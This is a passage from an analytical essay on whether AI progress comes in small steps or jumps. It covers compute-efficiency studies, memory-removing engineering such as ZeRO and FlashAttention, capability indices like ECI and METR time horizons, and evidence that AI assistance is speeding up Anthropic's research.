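Published models show how far individual developers depart from the trend, although such comparisons lack the controls of an experiment. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. (Thompson is also an author of Ho and colleagues' paper and of Gundlach and colleagues'.)

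At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The training compute of the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by 7.5x. Away from the frontier, efficiency varied much more. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even within a company, after allowing for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

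The large spreads that Mertens and colleagues found are good evidence that single models can be far off the trend, but weak evidence that a company could make the frontier jump as far by applying its most efficient recipe to its largest run. Many of the efficient models are small, and their recipes may not scale. Microsoft had the highest estimate, at 60.5x, but its Phi models learned partly from synthetic text written by other models, and Epoch AI notes that the usual count leaves out the compute that went into those other models. The unexplained part also includes fine-tuning for particular subjects, and the gap within companies grew to 186x on a mathematics test.

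### Engineering that FLOP counts leave out

All these studies measure efficiency in FLOPs, so faster kernels and better parallelism schemes appear in their statistics only as additional compute.

Byrnes illustrates the problem with a company whose utilization falls and then recovers. Suppose the company has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, and trains for 100 days at 60% utilization. It then buys another 10,000 chips. The larger cluster loses more time to communication, so utilization drops to 40% until engineers restore it.

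| Stage | Chips | Utilization | FLOPs in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cluster | 10,000 | 60% | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Larger cluster, before the fixes | 20,000 | 40% | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Larger cluster, after the fixes | 20,000 | 60% | 10.4 × 10²⁵ |

A researcher who estimates compute from the model's parameters and tokens, as Mertens and colleagues do, will find that compute doubled and the methods stayed the same. The new chips alone increased useful compute by a third. The engineers then increased it by a further 50%, which is 59% of the total gain on a log scale. It is also fair to credit the chips for the gain, because the engineers only restored the old utilization and could not have doubled the output without the new chips.

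Real utilization figures fit this pattern. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collected published values, including 30% on a single Nvidia chip in 2019, 46% on about 6,000 Google chips in 2022, 55% on about 12,000 chips in 2024 and 39% on 32,000 chips for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Utilization varied by less than a factor of two, while the clusters became thousands of times larger. Engineers kept these growing clusters about as busy as a single chip, but a chart of utilization alone would make it look as if they had achieved little.

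The speedrun records both time and code, so it can be used to check how much FLOP counts miss. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that changes other than FLOP savings made training only about 1.1 times faster between 2024 and early 2026. However, the starting program was already well optimized, and the speedrun always used eight chips. He estimates such gains at about 2.25x for the largest GPT-2 model between 2019 and 2024, but the underlying figures are so uncertain that the true value could be negligible or several times higher.

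Gundlach adds that much of this engineering enables scaling. Multi-query attention, for example, reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, it does little for small models but became crucial in larger ones, where memory was scarce. Patel and Han similarly think that model research in general mattered less for saving FLOPs than for letting developers use more of them.

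The 88% figure therefore does not show that systems engineering was unimportant. Ho and colleagues estimate that physical training compute has grown about a millionfold since 2014, more than the gain they attribute to better methods. That growth includes any contribution from kernels, parallelism schemes and memory savings that made larger runs possible.

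## Case reports of engineering that removed a barrier at once

Enabling engineering makes possible training runs that older methods couldn't do at all, for example because the model didn't fit into the chips' memory. Anyone with the new code and enough chips can then train a model of a size that nobody could train a month earlier.

The best objection to inferring smooth progress from small engineering gains is that engineering can also remove a barrier all at once. The history of AI has several possible examples. The barrier was real in each, but only AlexNet clearly advanced a public measure of performance by more than a year's worth of progress.

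### Two limits on memory

Training a model takes far more memory than storing it. With 16-bit arithmetic and the widely used Adam optimizer, each parameter needs 16 bytes, as Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, calculated. The parameter itself takes 2 bytes, and its gradient, the slope that tells the optimizer which way to change it, takes another 2. The optimizer also keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs

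70 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² bytes,

or about 1.1 terabytes. That would fill 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before they stored any intermediate results. Buying more chips doesn't help under plain data parallelism, because every chip has to hold the whole 1.1 terabytes. In 2019, when good chips had 32 gigabytes, Rajbhandari and colleagues found that plain data parallelism ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion.

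Long texts run into a different limit. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which compare the tokens of a text with one another in parallel. The standard code for a head writes one number to memory for every pair of tokens. For a text of 32,768 tokens at 2 bytes per number, this matrix takes up

32,768² × 2 bytes ≈ 2.1 × 10⁹ bytes,

or about 2 gigabytes. A layer with 32 heads would need 69 gigabytes, nearly a whole chip, for a single text. At GPT-2's length of 1,024 tokens, the matrix takes only 2 megabytes per head, so a text 32 times as long needs about a thousand times as much memory.

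### The graphics-chip code behind AlexNet

Graphics chips contain hundreds of small processors that do the same arithmetic on different numbers at once. They suit convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at thousands of positions in an image, because the result at one position doesn't depend on the result at another. In 2011, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, described code that gave each artificial neuron its own thread, a separate stream of instructions on the chip. With this code, the researchers could train large networks in days instead of months.

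Cireşan and colleagues weren't the first to use graphics chips. Researchers had trained convolutional networks on them since 2006, and by 2009 the best code was about a hundred times faster than code for ordinary processors, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). The chips had also become easier to program in 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, a system for writing general programs. Before that, programmers had to disguise their calculations as graphics operations. But Cireşan and colleagues note that earlier versions either relied on general-purpose libraries or were hard-coded around the limits of particular chips, which made it difficult to try different network designs.

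The speedup improved accuracy only slightly at first. Cireşan and colleagues cut the error rate from the previous best of 20.40% to 19.51% on a standard set of tiny colour photographs, and from 2.87% to 2.53% on a set of images of toys. Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that their network won four image-recognition contests in 2011, but these used small datasets and didn't persuade the rest of the field.

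Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, had written fast code for convolutional networks, and his fellow student Ilya Sutskever persuaded him to try it on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Krizhevsky extended the code to two graphics cards because the network didn't fit in the 3 gigabytes of memory on one. He spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom, and each training run took five to six days. On hardware a hundred times slower, a single run would have taken about a year and a half.

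AlexNet produced a public jump equal to three to six years of earlier progress by AI Impacts' estimates, although the earlier trend is based on only two contests. The fast code was necessary for the jump, but comparable code had existed for at least a year and had produced only small improvements. The jump came from combining fast code with a dataset large enough to make a big network worthwhile.

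### Dividing a model among chips

AlexNet was an early example of a network split between two chips. By 2018, language models were approaching the memory limit of a single chip, and over the next two years engineers published three main ways to overcome it.

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers among chips. In its simplest form, it leaves most of the chips idle, because a chip that holds later layers must wait for the earlier ones, as *torchgpipe* (2020) explains. *GPipe* (2018) reduces the waiting by splitting each batch of training examples into smaller pieces and sending them through one after another. With eight equally fast chips and an undivided batch, each chip works an eighth of the time. With 32 pieces, the whole pass takes 39 turns and each chip works for 32 of them, or 82% of the time. GPipe's speedup was almost linear in the number of chips.

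Tensor parallelism splits the work inside each layer. A layer multiplies its input X by a matrix of parameters A, then applies a simple function f to every number in the result. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) divided A by columns, so that one chip calculates f(XA₁) while another calculates f(XA₂), and neither has to wait for the other. It divided the next matrix by rows, so that each chip produces a partial result, and the chips then exchange these results and add them together. The method needs only four such exchanges per layer in each training step. A 2018 framework, Mesh-TensorFlow, could already split matrices in this way, but it required developers to rewrite their models and use a special compiler. *Megatron-LM* needed only a few extra lines in an ordinary program.

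A single 32-gigabyte chip could train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at 30% of the chip's peak speed. Shoeybi and colleagues trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 chips, with each chip running at 76% of the single chip's speed. But their method of splitting a model across chips requires the chips to exchange so much data that it works well only within one server, where connections are fast. When Rajbhandari and colleagues spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, each chip ran at less than 5% of its peak speed.

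ZeRO keeps data parallelism, but each chip stores only a share of the training state instead of a full copy, and fetches the rest when needed. The method has three stages, and their memory savings can be calculated from the 16 bytes of training state per parameter.

| What the chips divide among themselves | Memory per chip for 70 billion parameters on 64 chips | Largest model on 64 chips of 32 gigabytes |
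|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,120 GB | 2 billion parameters |
| Optimizer state | 293 GB | 7.6 billion |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 155 GB | 14.4 billion |
| Optimizer state, gradients and parameters | 17.5 GB | 128 billion |

The last column counts only the training state, so practical limits are lower. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) cites the same limits for the three stages. Each stage multiplies the size of the largest model that fits by between about two and nine, but with this method alone, only the third stage makes it possible to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 80-gigabyte chips. The third stage also increases communication by half, and the 2019 experiments used only the first two stages, combined with tensor parallelism.

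With that combination, Rajbhandari and colleagues ran models of 100 billion parameters on 400 chips, more than ten times as fast as the best earlier system. Microsoft used the method to train Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and was then the largest language model.

Some test results improved a lot and others only a little. The 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron model lowered the best perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles from 15.8 to 10.8 (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it raised the best score from 63.2% to 66.5%. Shoeybi and colleagues had also assembled 174 gigabytes of training text, so the gains did not come from the parallelism scheme alone. The results are also hard to convert into months of progress.

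GPT-3 better shows how far the parallelism schemes could move the frontier. By the same 16-byte calculation, its 175 billion parameters needed about 2.8 terabytes of training state. Holding that much takes at least 88 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each, so OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 without splitting it across chips. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing more than tenfold a year at the time. GPT-3 was roughly ten times the size of its largest predecessor, so if the two were trained on similar amounts of text, it was less than a year ahead of that trend.

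### FlashAttention

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) removed the attention barrier with a new kernel, a program that runs on the graphics chip. A graphics chip has a large main memory and a tiny, much faster one beside its processors. On the A100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, the main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and moves up to 2 terabytes a second, while the fast memory totals about 20 megabytes and moves roughly 19 terabytes a second. Standard attention code writes the whole matrix of token comparison scores to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, and writes the result out again. FlashAttention processes the matrix in blocks small enough for the fast memory, so it never has to store the whole matrix.

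The difficulty is that the weights depend on the whole row. A score x gets the weight eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ over all the scores in its row, so a program that has seen only one block doesn't know the sum. FlashAttention keeps two running numbers per row, the highest score so far, m, and the sum ℓ of e^(x − m). When a second block arrives, it combines them as

m = max(m₁, m₂),

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) × ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) × ℓ₂.

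If the first block has the scores 1 and 3 and the second has 2 and 5, then m₁ is 3, ℓ₁ is 1.135, m₂ is 5 and ℓ₂ is 1.050. The combined ℓ is 0.135 × 1.135 + 1.050 = 1.203, the same value as computing it from all four scores at once. The result is exact, whereas many earlier methods for speeding up attention were approximate.

Training also needs the matrix a second time, to work out how to change the parameters. FlashAttention calculates it again instead of storing it. In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, this raised the amount of arithmetic by 13%, but FlashAttention cut the data moved to and from main memory from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4, and the time for the operation from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3. Judged by FLOP count alone, FlashAttention would look slightly worse than standard attention.

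How much FlashAttention sped up a whole training run depended on the code it replaced. It trained the smallest GPT-2 3.5 times as fast as a popular public library and 1.7 times as fast as Megatron's well-tuned code. On BERT, a language model that reads only 512 tokens at a time, it beat Nvidia's record time by 15%. If the cost of training halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, these speedups equal about 14 months, 6 months and 7 weeks of progress. Companies at the frontier already had good code, so their gains were probably closer to the lower figures.

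The same kernel removed a barrier on longer texts. Its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of the length, and Dao and colleagues measured reductions of up to 20 times. In one of their tests, Path-X, a transformer receives an image as a sequence of about 16,000 tokens, one per pixel, and must decide whether a path connects two points. Earlier transformers had run out of memory or scored no better than chance. A transformer using FlashAttention got 61.4% right, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of FlashAttention that skips some comparisons between tokens got 63.1% right on a similar test with 64,000 tokens, which uses larger images but relatively shorter paths.

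On ordinary text, longer contexts brought only gradual gains, as the results for the smallest GPT-2 show.

| Code | Context in tokens | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron | 1,024 | 4.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 1,024 | 2.7 days | 18.2 |
| FlashAttention | 2,048 | 3.0 days | 17.6 |
| FlashAttention | 4,096 | 3.6 days | 17.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the first doubling. On a test with legal cases, the score rose from 72.2 at 512 tokens to 80.7 at 8,192, then fell to 79.2 at 16,384. Among these results, therefore, only Path-X shows a clear jump, and it is an artificial task that few people outside the field had reason to notice.

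FlashAttention also had predecessors. Dao and colleagues describe its two main techniques, working in blocks and recalculating, as well established. They built on Nvidia code for fast attention and thank Markus Rabe and Charles Staats for discussing the attention algorithm that Rabe and Staats had developed. That algorithm, which *Advancing Transformer Architecture in Long-Context Large Language Models* (2023) lists as memory-efficient attention, had already overcome the memory limit without approximating. FlashAttention also made exact attention fast, which gave people a reason to use it even for short texts.

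### Attention variants for long contexts

FlashAttention solved the memory problem in training, but generating text creates another. For every earlier token, each attention head stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. The chip must read the entire cache to generate each new token.

Take a model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, whose keys and values are lists of 128 numbers at 2 bytes each. One token of text occupies

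2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 2.6 megabytes.

A text of 4,000 tokens then needs about 10 gigabytes, which is manageable, but one of 128,000 tokens needs 336 gigabytes. Reading 336 gigabytes at 2 terabytes a second takes 168 milliseconds of chip time for every new token, so the model would generate about six tokens a second per chip if it did nothing else.

In 2019, multi-query attention reduced the cache by having all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this made longer contexts practical but the models performed somewhat worse. Grouped-query attention later recovered much of the loss by having each small group of heads share its own set. With eight sets for 64 heads, the cache in the example shrinks to 42 gigabytes and the reading time to 21 milliseconds. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention then stored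 a compressed version of the keys and values, with even less loss of quality.

Several other improvements contributed. PagedAttention cut the memory that servers wasted on fragmented and duplicated caches. YaRN let developers train a model mostly on short texts and then adapt it to long ones with little extra training. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that smaller caches also increase FlashAttention's savings, because there is less data to move.

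The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), credits grouped-query attention and its relatives with increasing the length of text a model can accept roughly a hundredfold, from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands, without a redesign of the hardware. Their effect on capability is much harder to determine. Byrnes considers these methods very important but found no good way to quantify them, and the years between multi-query attention and its successors make a single jump unlikely. There was a jump for particular uses, since a model that accepts 8,000 tokens can't answer questions about a whole novel unless someone splits the book into pieces.

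### Larger servers and sparse attention

In 2025, AI companies began to move from eight-chip servers to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips linked fast enough to work almost like one chip. The eight-chip servers each had between 0.64 and 1.44 terabytes of fast memory, while the rack has about 14. The largest mixture-of-experts models now have about 10 trillion parameters, according to Millidge. At one byte per parameter, such a model needs 10 terabytes. That would require seven of the eight-chip servers with the most memory, but it fits in one rack with room left for the caches.

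The rack also matters for training, because in reinforcement learning a model generates huge numbers of attempted solutions, and the speed of generation limits how much it can learn. But developers could already spread a model over several servers if they accepted slower communication, so going past the old limit was much more expensive but not impossible. Companies also bought more chips, expanded reinforcement learning and changed their data during the same period, so nobody can say how many months of progress came from the racks. As with lower-precision arithmetic, much of the improvement came from the hardware.

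Software has also extended the limit on context length. In sparse attention, the model keeps the whole cache but reads only the parts that seem relevant to the next token. DSA, one of the best current methods, chooses these parts with the indexer, a small attention block that needs little compute. Millidge expects such methods to make contexts of more than 10 million tokens practical. That is about eight months of experience at 40,000 tokens a day, a rough guess at what a person reads or thinks. However, the indexer still compares each token with all the earlier ones, so compute still grows with the square of the length, though from a much lower starting point.

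### Research as the removal of constraints

Millidge thinks these cases are typical of research on network design. In his view, the main purpose of such research is to remove the next obstacle to making models larger, and any improvement at small sizes is a side effect. People often imagine it instead as a search for small changes that lower the loss at a fixed size.

One of his examples is normalizing the numbers that attention heads compare. In large models these numbers can grow until the arithmetic overflows and training becomes unstable. The fix hardly affects a small model's loss, but he considers it vital for a large one. Shoeybi and colleagues met a similar obstacle in 2019, when versions of BERT got worse as they got bigger. After they rearranged the normalization and the connections around it, larger models once again performed better than smaller ones.

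This is a serious problem for the controlled experiments that credit two innovations with most of the efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues measured changes to normalization in models of 3.6 million parameters, where a fix for instability in large models would show little or no benefit. Patel and Han make the same point about their own result, in which data improved efficiency more than model design did. They write that as models, contexts and clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory and bandwidth run out, and training becomes too slow. They think much of model research has gone into pushing these limits back, and count FlashAttention, mixture of experts and sparse attention among the most important examples.

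In a companion essay, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Millidge describes smooth scaling as something the field had to achieve. It required a training objective that keeps rewarding better predictions, data rich enough to keep learning from, a network that stays stable as it grows, a reliable optimizer, and systems that can run it all. A failure in any of these would have spoiled the results, which may explain why researchers didn't discover scaling laws earlier. He says the systems are now often the hardest part, since researchers have largely solved the rest.

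The same account can support either side of the continuity debate. If progress needs five things at once, improvements to four of them have no visible effect until the fifth arrives, as with improvements in aircraft before the first Atlantic crossing. But Millidge suspects that bottlenecks begin as small inefficiencies and get worse with scale until progress becomes impossible, rather than appearing suddenly. Engineers who see their chips slowing down therefore have a warning and a reason to start on the problem early. Millidge writes from experience in training models and offers no measurements, so his essays are better evidence about what engineers work on than about how much each fix contributed.

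By his account, scaling laws look regular partly because engineers removed each obstacle before it stopped the trend. The regularity therefore gives no assurance that they will remove the next one in time.

### How quickly growth follows

Defenders of continuity can reply that removing a barrier only permits growth, and someone still has to supply the money, chips and time. For example, ZeRO calculated that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 chips, with 16 gigabytes of training state on each, but didn't try to train one because that could have taken more than a year. At the speed ZeRO measured for smaller models, those chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in a year. That is enough to train the model on roughly 200 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the number used to train Reflection's Beam.

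FlashAttention left a similar limit in place. It removed the need to store the matrix of comparisons but not the need to calculate it, so a text 32 times as long still requires about a thousand times as much arithmetic for attention. Loss also falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times as much compute removes only 19% of the loss that a better model could avoid, according to the curve Gundlach and colleagues fitted to transformers. A company that suddenly became able to use ten times as much compute would see a clear but less than tenfold improvement.

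The counter-reply is that the money, chips and time may already be available. Resources that a barrier makes useless can keep accumulating, and this overhang can be used quickly once the barrier falls. AlexNet needed only two graphics cards, which had cost about $500 each new. CUDA had been available since 2007 and ImageNet since 2009. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* shows that only one or two entries in the 2012 ImageNet contest used deep learning, and almost all of them did a year later.

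Suppose the amount of compute companies can afford grows fourfold a year, but a memory limit prevents them from using more than they do today. If engineers remove the limit after two years, companies can immediately use 16 times as much. Progress would be flat for two years, and then two years' worth would arrive in one step. That step would look like a large discontinuity to a forecaster who had fitted a trend to the flat years, but like a return to the old trend to one who had fitted it to the decade before. The size of the step depends much more on how long the barrier lasted than on how clever the solution was.

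The cases roughly fit this pattern. Before AlexNet, graphics chips had been easy to program for five years and ImageNet had existed for three, and the jump was worth three to six years of progress. Memory began to limit model size around 2019, when GPT-2 was slightly too large to train with plain data parallelism on one of the better chips. GPipe existed by then, and Megatron-LM and ZeRO followed within the year, so little unused compute had time to build up. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a field with many well-paid engineers looking for the next bottleneck will leave smaller overhangs than one with a few graduate students trying an unpopular method.

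Overhangs can still build up unnoticed. Brunborg's entry in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the training time by 83% without new hardware, by using processors that had sat idle in every contestant's machine. A new kind of AI could leave much more unused. Byrnes describes a long-running disagreement over whether people who start on a new machine-learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, or need thousands of person-years of small improvements to get there. He leans towards the first view and thinks the history of language models gives it weak support. He also expects a future kind of AI that needs very little compute to train. If he is right about both, shortages of chips and money would do little to slow its spread, and engineers would find most of the small gains soon after the first version worked.

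## Capability scores of frontier models over time

Engineering records show what became cheaper or newly possible, but not how much more capable the finished models were. Forecasters usually judge capability gains from two measures that each combine many tests into one trend. Both show that leading models have improved in fairly small steps since 2023, though the trend became much steeper during 2024.

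### How many tests become one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model's ability. The index assumes that a model of ability C gets a share of the marks on a benchmark equal to

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50%, a model one unit better gets 73%, and a model two units better gets 88%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together. Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, but enough of them overlap to put every model on one scale. The units are arbitrary. On the current scale Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has about 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

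METR's time horizon comes from a similar curve, with difficulty measured in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on two collections of longer tasks and 66 new shorter ones. The model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is then roughly

1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the time horizon.

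Whether progress on these measures looks smooth depends on the scale. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. That gain is larger in hours than all earlier gains combined, but it amounts to about 1.3 doublings, or roughly nine months of progress at the average pace since 2019. The gain may also have been much smaller or larger, because METR had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.6 properly and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

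Forecasters usually plot time horizons in doublings, but equal numbers of doublings need not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement would therefore look like a speed-up through that range and a slowdown afterwards.

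The ECI avoids this problem, and its scores for leading models show no large jumps. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for models that set a new record after GPT-5. Over these ten months, the record score rose at an average rate of about 15 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI | Months since last record | Gain, in months of average progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
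| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

No release gained more than about a month on the average pace. Each recent score is uncertain by about three points either way, which is about as large as the biggest step. Competition among several companies for the record also hides much of the batching that makes one company's releases look like jumps.

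### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Progress that comes in small steps can still accelerate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning programs.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long passage of text before they answer, and a separate line for all other models. A third was a line with at most one bend. The other five steepen over time, and the most extreme reaches infinity on a finite date.

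A flexible curve can always fit the past better than a rigid one, so the researchers compared the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured its error on scores from the following six months, then added the next model and repeated this. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

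On three of the four measures, progress clearly sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so it is unclear from these data whether progress changed pace once or is still accelerating.

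A single straight line fitted WeirdML scores best, showing no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

These results support the claim that AI progress comes in small steps but weaken the claim that its trends are safe to extrapolate. If the slope doubles, a forecast that extends the old line will be too low after two years by two years of progress at the old rate, or by four if the slope triples. Either error is far larger than any release in the table could cause, and the averaging argument does not rule out such a change in slope. The two-line fit also relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2023 could have put models into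 a category that did not yet exist.

### What changed in 2024

The simplest interpretation is that reasoning models were a new method and that their arrival was a real but modest discontinuity. AI Impacts found the same combination in older technologies, where a sharp change in a trend's growth rate usually coincided with a jump. If so, a forecaster should expect a similar break from the next new method but could not tell from the current trend when it would come.

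A second reading is that the speedup is temporary. Companies at first spent little on reinforcement learning, the stage that produces reasoning models, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total budgets until it took up a large share of those budgets. One forecaster who held this view early in 2026 expected the time horizon to return to its old doubling time of seven months by the end of the year. Instead, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months as of November. The catch-up in reinforcement learning spending may have lasted longer than expected, or something else may now be driving the speedup.

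Reasoning models also use far more compute to answer each question, so some of the rise in scores may come from spending more per task. A company can raise that spending quickly, and a chart of the best score at any price doesn't show the increase. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and greater spending on answers all arrived within a few months of one another, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects.

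The choice of tests may partly explain the acceleration. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics problems, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may have accelerated less on tasks whose answers a computer can't check.

A more technical criticism, which one forum writer has developed at length, is that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones. Moving to sharper tests can make steady progress look faster if the statistical model underestimates the difference in sharpness. METR's collection has a similar break between its shortest tasks and its longer ones, so the two measures might share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The ECI does allow for differences in sharpness, so this distortion could explain a doubling only if the fit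 were off by a good deal. The criticism still can't be dismissed, because WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such break, is the measure that shows no acceleration.

### One speedup at each company

The frontier score is the highest score of any company's model at the time, so it can start rising faster even if no single company's scores do. Suppose one company's score is 100 and rises by 10 points a year, while another's is 80 and rises by 20. The second company overtakes the first after two years, and the frontier score then rises by 20 points a year instead of 10.

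AI revenue has followed a similar pattern. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the leading companies' combined revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in early 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's grew tenfold a year. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

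In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the ECI by company in a comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The 2024 speedup came from OpenAI, whose rate of improvement roughly doubled. OpenAI pulled so far ahead that its trend became almost identical to the frontier trend. Anthropic's models showed no speedup that year, but their rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Because their initial rate had been slightly higher than OpenAI's, Anthropic caught up and took the lead.

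Each company therefore sped up once, by about a factor of two, and the frontier is not moving at four times its original rate. Most people attribute the first speedup to reasoning models and the second to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests that both may have the same cause, with Anthropic scaling up reinforcement learning about a year later. The data for a single company are sparse and noisy, but this explanation involves only one cause and accounts for why the two speedups look so alike.

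### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, which had much better access to Anthropic than outside analysts do, reached a different conclusion. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

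The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. In either case, the higher estimate applies to one company and is a poor guide to the industry.

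METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. This only partly conflicts with nostalgebraist's explanation. A company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without its total compute growing faster, and that shift could have started the speedup before AI assistance sustained it. But AI assistance would then have had to take over as the effect of the shift faded, with little visible change in the slope.

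Outsiders can't check which account is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR quotes one Anthropic researcher who preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

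METR's conclusion still deserves some weight, because its staff saw the missing evidence and took no payment. But even METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so the 80% figure is best treated as an informed guess.

If the guess is roughly right, it matters a good deal for the argument from small gains. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability depends on both compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to make up the whole difference. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. To double the total, methods must then improve three times as fast:

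½ + (½ × 3) = 2.

Cotra's own estimate is an increase of 2.5 to 3 times. An increase that large would mean that many separate improvements now depend on the same AI systems, and averaging smooths progress much less when gains share a cause.

### Whether Mythos was a jump

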